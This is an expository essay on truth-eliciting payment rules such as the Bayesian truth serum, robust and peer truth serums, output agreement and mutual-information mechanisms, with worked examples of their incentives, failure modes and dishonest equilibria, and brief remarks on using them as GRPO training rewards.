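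When a question has many possible answers, people have to make many predictions. Hosseini and colleagues wanted to recover rankings, and even four items can be ranked in 24 ways, so they asked for less detailed predictions and applied the rule to two items at a time.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule depends on honest reports but gives people no reason to be honest, so those who want to change the result can lie about their predictions. If all the yes-voters in the coin example predicted 0% yes votes, the average prediction would drop to 26%. The actual 60% would exceed that prediction, and "yes" would win.

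Prelec's Bayesian truth serum of 2004 supplies that reason by paying for both reports. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of the group will give each possible answer. Her score has two parts:

information score = log(actual share of her answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares for her answer)

prediction score = sum over all answers of [actual share × log(her predicted share / actual share)]

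The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the predictions and then converts that average back to a share. The information score is positive when an answer is more common than this mean prediction. The prediction score is zero when a respondent predicts every share exactly, and negative otherwise. A respondent's total score is the information score plus the prediction score, and a designer can give the prediction score more or less weight.

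In the coin example, the geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is 0.78^0.6 × 0.66^0.4 ≈ 0.730, and for "no" it is 0.22^0.6 × 0.34^0.4 ≈ 0.262. With natural logarithms and a large population, a yes-voter's information score is log(0.6/0.730) ≈ −0.20, and a no-voter's is log(0.4/0.262) ≈ +0.42. The scores in both worlds are:

| Correct answer | Respondent's answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
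|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (60% vote yes) | Yes | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| No (60% vote yes) | No | +0.42 | −0.01 | +0.42 |
| Yes (90% vote yes) | Yes | +0.16 | −0.05 | +0.11 |
| Yes (90% vote yes) | No | −0.83 | −0.16 | −0.99 |

The serum rewards the minority when the minority is right and the majority when the majority is right, without using the correct answer.

For honest and ideal respondents, the total score equals the logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, plus a constant that is the same for everyone. Respondents who gave the correct answer a higher probability therefore score higher, even if they are in the minority. When "no" is correct, no-voters, who gave it 80%, score +0.42, and yes-voters, who gave it 40%, score −0.28. The gap is log(0.8/0.4) ≈ 0.69, up to rounding. This link between honesty and correctness holds only under the model's assumptions. A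 yes-voter who scores −0.28 has still answered honestly, but her coin pointed to the wrong answer.

With equal weights, the scores in a group always add up to zero. The average information score is the sum over answers of

actual share × (log of actual share − log of mean prediction)

and the average prediction score is the same sum with its sign reversed. In the first world of the table, for instance, 0.6 × (−0.277) + 0.4 × 0.416 = 0. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, who use the serum as a training reward, point out that this is true of any reports, honest or not. A group can't raise its total by colluding, although it can still settle into a dishonest equilibrium.

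A reward with an average of zero also suits GRPO, which subtracts the group's average anyway. If the respondents were ten samples with six votes for "yes", GRPO would turn the rewards of −0.28 and +0.42 into advantages of −0.82 and +1.22. The gold reward gave the same advantages in the lily puzzle. But the calculation assumes that each sample predicts the other answers as an ideal respondent would, and a language model may not.

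### Why honesty is an equilibrium

In a large population where everyone else is honest, one respondent's reports barely change the group's answer shares or mean predictions. Her prediction therefore affects only her prediction score, and her answer affects only her information score, so she can choose each separately.

She doesn't know whether 60% or 90% of the votes will be yes, but the logarithmic formula gives her the highest expected score if she honestly reports the share she expects. If her coin came up "yes", she expects 78%.

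Her best answer is also the honest one. She thinks there is a 60% chance that "yes" is correct. If she answers "yes", her expected information score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × (−0.20) ≈ +0.02. If she answers "no", it is 0.6 × (−0.83) + 0.4 × 0.42 ≈ −0.33. A person whose coin came up "no" expects +0.17 for answering "no" and −0.12 for answering "yes".

The general argument uses Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio inside the information score. Let j be the signal of some other respondent. Then for any answer k:

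actual share of k / share of k that j predicts = chance of the actual world given both k and j / chance of the actual world given j alone

When a respondent answers k, the logarithmic formula scores her as if she held the beliefs of someone who has signal k and has also seen j. Her score depends on how much probability those beliefs put on the actual world, compared with the beliefs of someone who has seen only j. On average, she scores highest when she is scored on her own beliefs, so she does best by reporting the signal she actually has.

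Honesty gives her the best expected score, but that score can be negative. A person whose coin came up "yes" expects a slightly negative total if she is honest and a worse one if she lies. A survey that paid real money based on these scores would also need to pay each participant a fixed fee, so that nobody expected to lose money by taking part.

### What breaks when the assumptions fail

The serum requires respondents to share a common prior, which means they start with the same beliefs about how likely each world is and how people answer in it. The surveyor doesn't have to know this prior, because the predictions reveal it. If respondents start with different beliefs, a prediction can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the respondent's answer, and the surprise is then weak evidence about the truth.

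Stuart_Armstrong shows how a shared mistake about other people can cause the same trouble. He imagines a viral headline that mocks a beauty queen for saying she studied in "the nation's capital, Canberra". People who think the capital is Sydney laugh at her geography, and people who know it is Canberra laugh at the idea that she has a doctorate. Nobody changes their answer, but everyone assumes that less intelligent readers will now say Canberra. Canberra's predicted share of the vote rises while its actual share stays the same, so the correct answer may no longer be surprisingly popular.

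In the coin example, a similar error would only have to lower the average prediction for "yes" from 73% to below 60% for the wrong answer to win. Lehmann notes that respondents in public data sets often have very different priors. The serum's two reports make it easy to check whether people's priors agree, but he found no study that reported doing so.

The second assumption, which economists call stochastic relevance, is that different signals lead to different beliefs about how others will answer. If 60% of people said "yes" in both worlds, everyone would predict 60%, whatever their coin showed. The actual share would match that prediction, so every honest respondent would score zero, and so would anyone who lied about their answer. Honesty would then be only a weak equilibrium, as it is when everyone is paid a flat fee.

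The surprisingly popular rule also fails when respondents have no evidence of the truth. Stuart_Armstrong imagines that Parliament secretly moves Australia's capital to Melbourne. Nobody in the survey knows about the move, so the share of votes for Melbourne is the same as if it had never happened. The rule can recover a correct minority answer only if that answer is more common when it is true than when it is false.

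The proof also needs a large population, and how large depends on the prior, which the surveyor doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three people, each of whom sees a "high" or "low" signal. Someone who sees "high" thinks another person has a 76% chance of seeing it too. If the others are honest, her expected total score is −0.450 if she is honest and +0.298 if she answers "low".

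This happens because a share calculated from so few reports is too coarse to match a precise forecast. The version of the serum for finite groups leaves out the respondent and one other person at a time, and adds a small correction so that no share is zero. With three people, this leaves one report to compare with the forecast, and the correction turns it into a share of either 67% or 33% for "high". Even if that one person says "high", 67% is below the 76% the respondent predicted, so "high" is scored as surprisingly unpopular. With many respondents and the same prior, honest answers would score better.

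Witkowski and Parkes also point out that the logarithm has no lower limit, so someone who predicts that nobody will give a particular answer can receive a score of negative infinity if somebody does.

### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes first published the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum in 2012. It replaces the logarithms with a different formula, which makes honesty an equilibrium for any group of three or more people, but it works only for questions with two possible answers.

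To score a respondent's answer, the rule picks two other people, a reference and a peer. It takes the reference's prediction for "yes" and moves it up if the respondent answered "yes", or down by the same distance if she answered "no". The distance is the largest that keeps both results between 0% and 100%. The rule then uses the adjusted number, q, as a forecast of the peer's answer and scores it:

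score if the peer says "yes" = 2q − q²

score if the peer says "no" = 1 − q²

It scores the respondent's own prediction against the peer's answer with the same formula and adds the two results. The total is always between 0 and 2, so nobody can lose money.

Suppose in the coin example both the respondent and her reference have seen "yes". The reference predicts 78%, which is 22 points below 100%. The rule moves this forecast up 22 points to 100% if the respondent answers "yes", and down 22 points to 56% if she answers "no". Given both signals, the true chance that the peer will say "yes" is about 81%. The 100% forecast is 19 points from that and the 56% forecast is 25, so she does better to answer "yes".

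This works in general because the expected loss under the quadratic formula is the square of the distance between the forecast and the respondent's belief, so the nearer of two forecasts always has the higher expected score. A logarithmic score doesn't guarantee this. If a respondent also knew what the reference had seen, her belief would be above the reference's prediction after a "yes" signal of her own and below it after a "no" signal. An honest answer therefore always moves the forecast toward her belief. The proof doesn't require a large number of respondents.

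The rule can also favour a correct minority. The reference's prediction lies exactly halfway between the two possible forecasts, so for a given reference, "yes" earns more on average than "no" if the actual share of yes votes is above that prediction, and less if it is below. This is the same comparison as in the surprisingly popular method, but with one person's prediction at a time. In the world where "no" is correct, no-voters average 0.73 on this part of the score and yes-voters average 0.60.

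Individual rewards are much less reliable than these averages. In this example, a yes-voter gets 1 if her peer also said "yes" and 0 if not, so 60% of the wrong answers get the full reward for this part.

Radanovic and Faltings (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, extended the approach to questions with any number of answers. Their rule needs only one peer:

information score = 1 / (the peer's predicted share for the respondent's answer) if the two answers match, and 0 otherwise

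A match scores higher when the peer expected the answer to be rare, and a separate score rewards accurate predictions, as before. In the coin example, two people who both say "yes" get 1/0.78 ≈ 1.28 each, and two who both say "no" get 1/0.34 ≈ 2.94 each. When "no" is correct, a yes-voter has a 60% chance of a match and averages 0.77, while a no-voter has a 40% chance and averages 1.18. When "yes" is correct, yes-voters average 1.15 and no-voters average 0.29.

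Radanovic and Faltings illustrate the incentive with a measurement that can be 0, 1 or 2. Someone who observes 0 thinks there is a 30% chance that her peer also observed 0, a 40% chance of 1 and a 30% chance of 2. If the rule paid a fixed sum for any match with her peer's report, she would report 1. But people who observe 1 predict that 60% of others will report it, so a match on 1 pays 1/0.6. Her expected payment is 0.3/0.3 = 1 for reporting 0, 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 for reporting 1 and 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for reporting 2, so she does best by reporting what she observed.

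The guarantee requires what Radanovic and Faltings call the self-predicting condition. A person who observes an answer must think it more common among others than she would have if she had observed anything else, though she doesn't have to think it the most common. The condition fits customers reporting how fast the service was at the same restaurant. A customer who was served slowly may still believe that most others were served quickly, but she thinks slow service is more common than she would have after a quick meal. The condition can fail if people observe different things or think others' observations are biased.

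Some condition of this kind is unavoidable. Radanovic and Faltings prove that no payment rule based on answers alone can make honesty an equilibrium for every set of self-predicting beliefs. Their proof swaps two answers in one set of beliefs to get another, then shows that no single table of payments makes honesty an equilibrium for both. Asking people to predict others' answers as well solves this problem for self-predicting beliefs. But with three or more possible answers, a rule that scores the answer and the prediction separately, as theirs does, still cannot make honesty an equilibrium for all beliefs.

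### When the surprisingly popular answer is wrong

Even with ideal respondents, the rule can only find the answer that best fits what they know. If all the available evidence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong. Prelec and colleagues suggest stating this limit in the question, for instance by asking whether a certain rise in temperature is more likely than not "given current evidence".

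A small group with a shared false belief poses a different problem. An anonymous commenter on Stuart_Armstrong's post asked what would happen if the question were "Does homeopathy cure cancer?" People who believe it does know that most others disagree with them, but most others may not know how many believers there are.

Suppose the correct answer is no, but 5% of respondents say yes and correctly predict that 5% will, while the other 95% say no and predict that only 1% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 1.2%, and the actual share is about four times as high, so the false answer is surprisingly popular. The Bayesian truth serum would give each person who said yes an information score of about +1.53, far more than the +0.42 that the correct minority earned in the coin example, because the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and predicted shares.

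Like the people who know about Harrisburg, the believers expect to be outvoted. Another commenter, Viliam, argued that the rule may therefore work for honest mistakes but not for tribal beliefs. People who are simply wrong about a capital city tend not to realise that anyone disagrees, whereas those who blame the disagreement on a conspiracy know about it and don't change their minds.

Stuart_Armstrong replied that the method presupposes rational respondents but can tolerate some irrational ones. If most people know about the conspiracy theorists, they will predict the theorists' votes, and the theory won't be surprisingly popular. In the example, the majority would need to predict just 5% or slightly more for the theory. This defence works only if the majority knows how common the false belief is. The theorem assumes this, since its respondents know how people would vote in each possible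 world.

There is also evidence that people with fringe beliefs often don't know how unpopular those beliefs are. Pennycook reports in *Overconfidently Conspiratorial* that, across eight studies with 4,181 US adults, believers in conspiracies overestimated how many people agreed with them by a factor of more than four. Such overestimates raise the predicted share of the false answer, which makes its actual share less surprising.

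With a group this small, however, the effect is weak. If the 5% predicted 20% support for their view and the majority still predicted 1%, the average prediction would rise only from 1.2% to about 2%, and the rule would still select the false answer. The believers would have to predict more than 80% to prevent that. If the majority instead predicted 4.5%, the believers' 20% prediction would raise the average to about 5.3%, and the rule would reject the false answer. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how well the majority estimates the size of a group whose views it doesn't share.

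## How can answers be scored only against other answers?

The Bayesian truth serum requires respondents to predict how the others will answer. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, prefer rules that ask only for the answer, because forms for collecting predictions are awkward to design and people reason badly about probabilities. But without predictions, the designer needs another way to tell when an answer is more common than usual. The original peer-prediction method required the designer to know beforehand how respondents' signals are related. According to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the designer can avoid this requirement by asking respondents for predictions, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or by giving each of them many similar questions.

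Suppose two honest respondents answer many yes-or-no questions of the same kind, and their answers fall out like this:

| | Peer says yes | Peer says no |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent says yes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Respondent says no | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each respondent says "yes" 60% of the time. One whose signal is "yes" expects her peer to say "yes" with probability 0.5/0.6 ≈ 83%, while one whose signal is "no" expects it with probability 0.1/0.4 = 25%.

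These are averages over all the questions. To see what happens to a correct minority, take one question on which 55% of a large group say "yes", 45% say "no", and "no" is right.

### Output agreement

Output agreement gives two respondents a score of 1 if their answers match and 0 if they don't. Lehmann traces it to the image-labelling game that von Ahn and Dabbish published in 2004, which paired players at random and banned certain words to make collusion harder. According to *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems* (2016), players wanted to match quickly, so they gave the most common tags even when these described the picture badly.

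Honesty is an equilibrium if, whichever signal a respondent gets, the peer most likely got the same one. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) calls this condition strong diagonalization. It holds in the table, where the chance that the peer got the same signal is 83% for one signal and 75% for the other. Two honest respondents match on 80% of questions and so earn 0.80 on average, but they would earn 1 if both always said "yes".

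On the test question, a "yes" matches a random peer 55% of the time and a "no" 45% of the time, so the correct minority answer, "no", gets a lower average reward. With two possible answers, GRPO turns these averages into exactly the same advantages as majority vote, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap and keeps only its direction. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) describes output agreement as a tool for cases where the majority has the correct answer.

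### Turning an answer into a forecast

The method of Miller and colleagues uses each answer to forecast what a peer will say, then rewards the answer for the quality of that forecast rather than for matching the peer's answer.

Peer prediction scores forecasts with a proper scoring rule. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets her highest expected score by stating the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. The logarithmic rule, which gives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to the actual outcome, is strictly proper. The quadratic rule in the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum is also strictly proper.

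In the running example, the designer turns a "yes" into a forecast that the peer will say "yes" with probability 83%, and a "no" into a forecast of 25%. He then looks at the peer's answer and pays the logarithmic score:

| Respondent's answer | Score if peer says yes | Score if peer says no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | log 0.83 ≈ −0.18 | log 0.17 ≈ −1.79 |
| No | log 0.25 ≈ −1.39 | log 0.75 ≈ −0.29 |

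A respondent whose signal is "no" expects a score of −0.56 if she answers "no" and −1.39 if she answers "yes". She doesn't have to calculate anything. If she trusts the designer to do the updating correctly and expects her peer to be honest, her honest answer produces the forecast she would have made herself. The designer can add a constant so that nobody expects to lose money, or scale up all the scores to make careful work worth the effort, without changing which answer is best.

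The method also works where output agreement fails. The buyer with a bad experience still gives the next buyer a 54% chance of a good one. Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 for writing "bad" and −0.75 for writing "good", so she does better by answering honestly.

On the test question, the average scores are −0.91 for "yes" and −0.89 for "no". The correct minority scores slightly higher, and would do so as long as fewer than about 56% of the group said "yes". This cut-off always lies between the two forecasts, here 25% and 83%, and its position depends on the scoring rule. In the Philadelphia example, where the forecasts were 78% and 66%, the cut-off is about 72%. Only 60% wrongly said "yes" there, so the original method would have given the correct minority a higher score.

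To do this, the designer must know the common prior. A trainer would need to know beforehand how often right and wrong answers occur together on this kind of question, which is close to knowing how often the majority is wrong.

### Paying more for rare matches

The peer truth serum needs much less. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, have the designer publish a distribution R of how common each answer is, usually a running count of earlier reports. The payment is:

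payment = 1 / R(answer) if the peer gives the same answer, and 0 otherwise

In the running example, R is 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", so a match on "yes" scores 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 and a match on "no" scores 1/0.4 = 2.5. A respondent whose signal is "yes" expects 0.83 × 1.67 ≈ 1.39 if she answers honestly and 0.17 × 2.5 ≈ 0.42 if she lies. A respondent whose signal is "no" expects 0.75 × 2.5 ≈ 1.88 if she answers honestly and 0.25 × 1.67 ≈ 0.42 if she lies. Across both signals, honest respondents average 1.58. Someone who ignores the questions and guesses averages exactly 1 whichever answer she gives, because the higher score for matching on a rarer answer is offset by the lower chance of a match.

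Honesty is an equilibrium if R is close to the respondents' common prior and each signal raises the probability of the matching answer by a larger factor than that of any other answer. The second of these is a version of the self-predicting condition. With R at 65% "good" and 35% "bad", the buyer with the bad product expects 0.54/0.65 ≈ 0.83 for answering "good" and 0.46/0.35 ≈ 1.31 for answering "bad", so she again has a reason to be honest.

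On the test question, "yes" earns 0.55/0.6 ≈ 0.92 on average and "no" earns 0.45/0.4 ≈ 1.13. The correct minority answer scores higher because "no" is more common on this question than usual. The surprisingly popular rule makes the same comparison, but uses people's predictions instead of the public distribution.

If the correct minority had instead said "yes", with 45% of the votes, they would earn 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 and the mistaken majority would earn 0.55/0.4 ≈ 1.38, a wider gap than under output agreement. The peer truth serum can score a correct minority above the majority only when the minority's answer is usually the rarer one. If all answers are equally common in R, as they would be for multiple-choice letters in random order, every match earns the same reward and the rule is equivalent to output agreement.

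R has to come from other questions or from earlier respondents. If a trainer counted the answers within the same group of samples, R would be 55% and 45% on the test question, and both answers would earn 1 on average, so the reward would carry no information.

An inaccurate R can also reward lying. Faltings and colleagues give an example with three answers, x, y and z, where R assigns one third to each but the respondents' common prior is 50%, 40% and 10%. Someone who observes z thinks 20% of others will report it, twice her prior. She would expect 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for saying z, but 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for saying x. Faltings and colleagues call such lies "helpful" because they add to answers that R understates. They prove that R still converges to the true distribution if the respondents' prior is more accurate than R. This helps someone who wants an accurate histogram, but it doesn't make individual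 reports honest.

### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

With many questions, the designer can measure how often two people would agree by chance. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, wanted to stop people from calling every image clean without looking at it. Their rule for yes-or-no questions works as follows:

1. Two respondents both answer one question, and the rule adds 1 if they match.
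2. The rule takes the respondent's answer to another question and the peer's answer to a different question again.
3. It subtracts 1 if those two unrelated answers match.

Respondents must not know which of their answers the rule will use for which step. In the running example, honest respondents match on the same question 80% of the time and on different questions 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so they earn 0.80 − 0.52 = 0.28. If both always say "yes", they match every time in both steps and earn 1 − 1 = 0. If only one always says "yes", that respondent earns 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A respondent who answers by tossing a coin also earns 0.

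Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, careful work is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher reward. A permutation equilibrium, in which everybody swaps "yes" and "no", gives the same reward of 0.28.

On the test question, the correct minority answer, "no", scores 0.45 − 0.52 = −0.07, while the majority answer, "yes", scores 0.55 − 0.52 = 0.03. The majority is still ahead because the subtracted part comes from other questions and doesn't depend on the answer to this one.

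Her total reward also depends on another use of her answer, in the subtraction for some other question. In one version of the rule, each answer enters exactly one subtraction, where a "yes" matches an unrelated answer 60% of the time and a "no" 40% of the time. Counting both uses, saying "yes" on the test question adds 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 to her total, and saying "no" adds 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05. So the correct minority gains from its answer, but the gain appears in the rewards for other questions.

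If a trainer used each question's score as the reward for the samples on that question, GRPO would subtract the group average, which would cancel the chance term and leave only output agreement. To keep the correction, the trainer would have to lower each sample's reward according to how common its answer is on other questions. Even that would do little for the lily puzzle. Hardly any other question has 24 or 47 as an answer, so the correction would be near zero for both, and the more frequent answer would still get the higher reward.

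### More than two possible answers

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can reward lying when some answers resemble each other. Suppose two people label photos as "ape", "monkey" or "leopard". They both say "ape" for 20% of photos, "monkey" for 20% and "leopard" for 30%. For the other 30%, one says "ape" and the other "monkey". If they answer honestly, they match 70% of the time on the same photo and 33.5% on different ones, and earn the difference, 0.365. If both say "monkey" whenever they would have said "ape", they always match on the same photo and match 58% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.42.

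Shnayder and colleagues show that answering honestly is safe under the simple rule when seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely for the peer. They checked this condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. It held for about a third of the grading questions with three options and for none of those with four or five, because when one grader gives 2 points, another is more likely to give 3.

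Their correlated agreement mechanism changes what counts as a match. For each pair of answers it compares two numbers:

difference = chance that the two answers occur together − chance that they would if unrelated

Two answers count as a match only if they occur together more often than they would if they were unrelated. "Ape" and "monkey" occur together 15% of the time in each order, against the 0.35 × 0.35 ≈ 12% expected by chance, so that pair now counts as a match. Honest respondents earn 0.42 and gain nothing by merging the labels. Uninformed reports still earn 0, because the differences between actual and expected frequencies add up to zero in every row and column.

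For the yes-or-no table, the differences are +0.14 for the two matching pairs and −0.14 for the mixed ones, so the mechanism gives the same scores as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, including on the test question. It penalises a minority less when the answers are similar. If a photo shows an ape and 55% say "monkey", both labels get the same score, so the correct label is neither penalised nor favoured, and a trainer would get no signal from that photo.

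The designer must either know which pairs have a positive difference or learn this from the reports. Shnayder and colleagues split the questions in two and use each half to decide what counts as a match in the other, so that no answer affects the rule used to score it. For a given accuracy, their proof requires a number of questions that grows with the cube of the number of possible answers.

### Paying for shared information

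A common principle lies behind most of these rules. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose paying each respondent for the mutual information between her reports and a peer's, meaning how much one set of reports reveals about the other. Shannon's standard measure is:

mutual information = sum over all pairs of answers of [chance of the pair × log(chance of the pair / chance if unrelated)]

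The mutual information for the running table is about 0.178. A respondent can't raise it by garbling her report, which means altering it without new knowledge of the peer's answer, for instance by lying, guessing or merging categories. If she turns half of her "no" answers into "yes" at random, the mutual information falls to 0.064, and if she always says "yes" it falls to 0. Honesty is therefore her best strategy whatever the others do, as long as her score equals the mutual information exactly.

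The original peer-prediction method fits this principle. Under the logarithmic rule, honest respondents in the running example score −0.495 on average. A forecaster who knew only that people say "yes" 60% of the time would average −0.673. The difference, 0.178, is the mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck fit the Bayesian truth serum and Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule into the same framework.

If everyone swaps "yes" and "no", their reports carry the same information, so they earn as much as honest reports would. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no truthful rule can avoid this if the designer doesn't know in advance how answers are distributed, because the reports alone don't show which label means what.

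Shannon's measure is also hard to pay exactly. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that, because of its logarithms, no fixed number of questions gives an estimate that is right on average. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, avoids the logarithms by using a determinant. For two answers it is:

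determinant = chance of both yes × chance of both no − chance of yes/no × chance of no/yes

In the running example, the determinant is 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.14. To calculate a respondent's reward, the designer splits the questions into two sets, counts the four combinations of answers in each set, and multiplies the determinants of the two sets of counts. After rescaling, an honest respondent's average reward is 0.14² ≈ 0.020. If she turns half her "no" answers into "yes", the determinant halves and her average reward falls to a quarter of that. If she always answers "yes", her reward is zero.

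Each set needs at least as many questions as there are possible answers, so yes-or-no questions require only four in total. But the guarantee holds only on average, and individual payments are very noisy. With four questions, a set's determinant is zero unless each respondent answers "yes" to one of its two questions and "no" to the other, and honest respondents in the running example would get nothing about 90% of the time. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) studies, among other problems, how quickly this noise shrinks as questions are added. Kong also has to assume that the questions look alike beforehand and that each respondent uses the same strategy on all of them.

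The determinant rule makes one payment for a whole set of questions, but we can still work out how the answer to the test question changes that payment. If the peer says "yes", answering "yes" instead of "no" raises the set's determinant by the number of times the peer says "no" elsewhere in the set. If the peer says "no", the same switch lowers the determinant by the number of times the peer says "yes" elsewhere. On average, the change is proportional to 0.55 × 0.4 − 0.45 × 0.6 = −0.05, so "no" is again the better answer. As with the peer truth serum, it stays better as long as fewer than 60% say "yes".

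### Does being right pay over many questions?

Some of these rules identify good respondents better than good answers. In Dasgupta and Ghosh's model, a respondent who is right with probability p, scored against a peer who is right with probability q, earns on average:

2 × share of questions where yes is right × share where no is right × (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The running table fits a group whose members are each right about 89% of the time, on questions where "yes" is right 63% of the time. In this group, someone who is right 95% of the time scores 0.33 instead of 0.28. If the peer is wrong more often than right, the last factor in the formula is negative, and greater accuracy lowers the score. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore assume that everyone who tries is right at least half the time, and suggest testing people beforehand.

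Kong proves something similar for the determinant rule. With at least three informative respondents, the difference between two respondents' expected pay is proportional to the difference in how informative their answers are about the truth. But the rule pays someone who gets every question wrong as much as someone who gets every question right, because her answers are equally informative if you can reverse them.

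Both results assume that respondents' errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. Popular mistakes break this assumption. Imagine 100 questions, with "yes" right on half of them. On 80 ordinary questions, 90% of people are right. On 20 misleading ones, only 20% are right, and "yes" is the right answer on half of each kind. Three respondents would earn the following per question:

| Respondent | Right answers | Same-question minus cross-question agreement | Determinant rule |
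|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, always right | 100 | 0.26 | 0.017 |
| Typical respondent | 76 | 0.29 | 0.021 |
| Right on ordinary questions, always wrong on misleading ones | 80 | 0.38 | 0.036 |

The determinant column shows the rescaled average for the whole set. All three respondents are honest, but under both rules the expert scores lowest and the respondent who makes every popular mistake scores highest. This is because the rules reward information that respondents have in common, and on the misleading questions most of them make the same error.

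The correct minority did better on the earlier test question only because "no" is the less common answer overall in that example, so 45% was more than its usual share. Here "yes" and "no" are equally common overall, so a minority answer can't be more common than usual. Scoring the 20 misleading questions separately wouldn't help the expert either. The agreement rule would give her −0.30 and the mistaken respondent +0.30, and the determinant rule would give them both the same score.

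## When do respondents coordinate on something other than the truth?

Nearly every payment rule has several equilibria in which respondents answer dishonestly, and they can settle on one of these instead of the truth. If honesty is also an equilibrium, nobody gains by being the only one to lie, but the group may still earn more in a dishonest equilibrium.

Under output agreement in the running example, two honest respondents earn 0.80 each on average, and two who always say "yes" earn 1 each. Neither of the second pair would earn more by changing strategy alone, because an honest respondent would match a peer who always says "yes" only 60% of the time. Lehmann describes output agreement as a guessing game in disguise, in which respondents do best by guessing the majority opinion.

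### What a group can agree on instead

Everybody always saying "yes" is an uninformative equilibrium, since the answers don't depend on what anybody knows. In a permutation equilibrium, everybody swaps "yes" and "no", which misleads anyone who takes the answers literally. Respondents can agree on either openly, for instance by posting the most profitable strategy on a public blog.

Respondents can also coordinate without talking if they all base their answers on the same easily noticed feature. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give the example of students who grade each other's essays. Judging quality requires careful reading, but length and formatting are visible at a glance. If everyone grades by length, the grades agree closely but reveal little about quality.

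Suppose that in the running example everyone says "yes" when the question has an even number of words, and that half of the questions do. These respondents always match on the same question, and their answers vary from one question to the next, as honest answers would. Here is what each strategy earns per question if the whole group follows it:

| What everyone does | Output agreement | Original peer prediction | Same-question minus different-question agreement | Mutual information |
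|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 0.80 | −0.50 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Always says "yes" | 1.00 | −0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps "yes" and "no" | 0.80 | −0.52 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Follows the word count | 1.00 | −0.23 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last two rules make constant answers worthless, but answering according to word count scores higher than answering honestly under all four. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee for mutual information doesn't apply here, because it covers only respondents who garble their own signals, and the word count is a separate piece of information that everybody shares.

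Gao and colleagues prove that no rule that works without information about how signals are distributed can avoid this problem in every setting. Suppose respondents could report either of two signals in equilibrium, and one pays more. The payments don't depend on which signal the designer wants, so if the designer wants the lower-paying one, honesty is not the best-paid equilibrium. The problem is worse when observing the wanted signal takes effort, because respondents are then better off reporting one that takes no effort to observe, even if the two signals have identical statistics and pay the same.

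### How little it takes to leave the honest equilibrium

An honest group can switch gradually. Suppose that under output agreement, some respondents in the running example start saying "yes" when their signal is "no". Another respondent with a "no" signal used to expect her peer to say "yes" with probability 0.25. If a share x of respondents with "no" signals now say "yes", that probability rises to 0.25 + 0.75x. Once x exceeds one third, the probability is above 0.5, and she too does better to say "yes". Each further switch then increases the others' incentive to say "yes".

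At exactly one third, she earns the same either way, so this mixture is also an equilibrium, though an unstable one. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) identifies every equilibrium of the original peer-prediction method for yes-or-no questions. The method always has between seven and nine, and several are mixtures of this kind.

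The tipping points can be very close to honesty. In one of their examples, a restaurant's satisfaction rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 80%. A satisfied customer expects 62% of the others to be satisfied, and a dissatisfied one expects 57%. Under a quadratic scoring rule, honesty is narrowly an equilibrium, since a satisfied customer expects a score of 0.530 for telling the truth and 0.524 for lying. If more than about 6% of dissatisfied customers say they were satisfied, everyone does best to report being satisfied. If more than about 5% of satisfied customers say they were dissatisfied, everyone does best to report being dissatisfied.

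Honest customers earn about 0.52 on average in this example, while customers in a group that always says "satisfied" earn 0.715 each, and those in a group that always says "dissatisfied" earn 0.358. These figures follow from Kong and colleagues' payment table, although they write that both constant strategies earn 1.

Rules that compare many questions have no such tipping point towards a constant answer. Under the rule that subtracts agreement on different questions, a respondent with a "no" signal does better to say "no" unless all the others have started turning "no" into "yes". There is still a tipping point towards following the word count. If a share z of the group follows it and the rest are honest, following it earns 0.50z and honesty earns 0.28(1 − z), so following it earns more once about 36% of the group does so.

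Careful work is also worthwhile only if enough other respondents do it, as Kong and Schoenebeck show for rules that pay for mutual information. If the others either work honestly or guess, a careful respondent's pay is proportional to the share who work. Suppose finding the answer takes her effort worth 0.05 per question. She earns 0.178 times the share of honest peers, so the work is worthwhile only if at least 28% of the others do it.

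### Making the truth pay best

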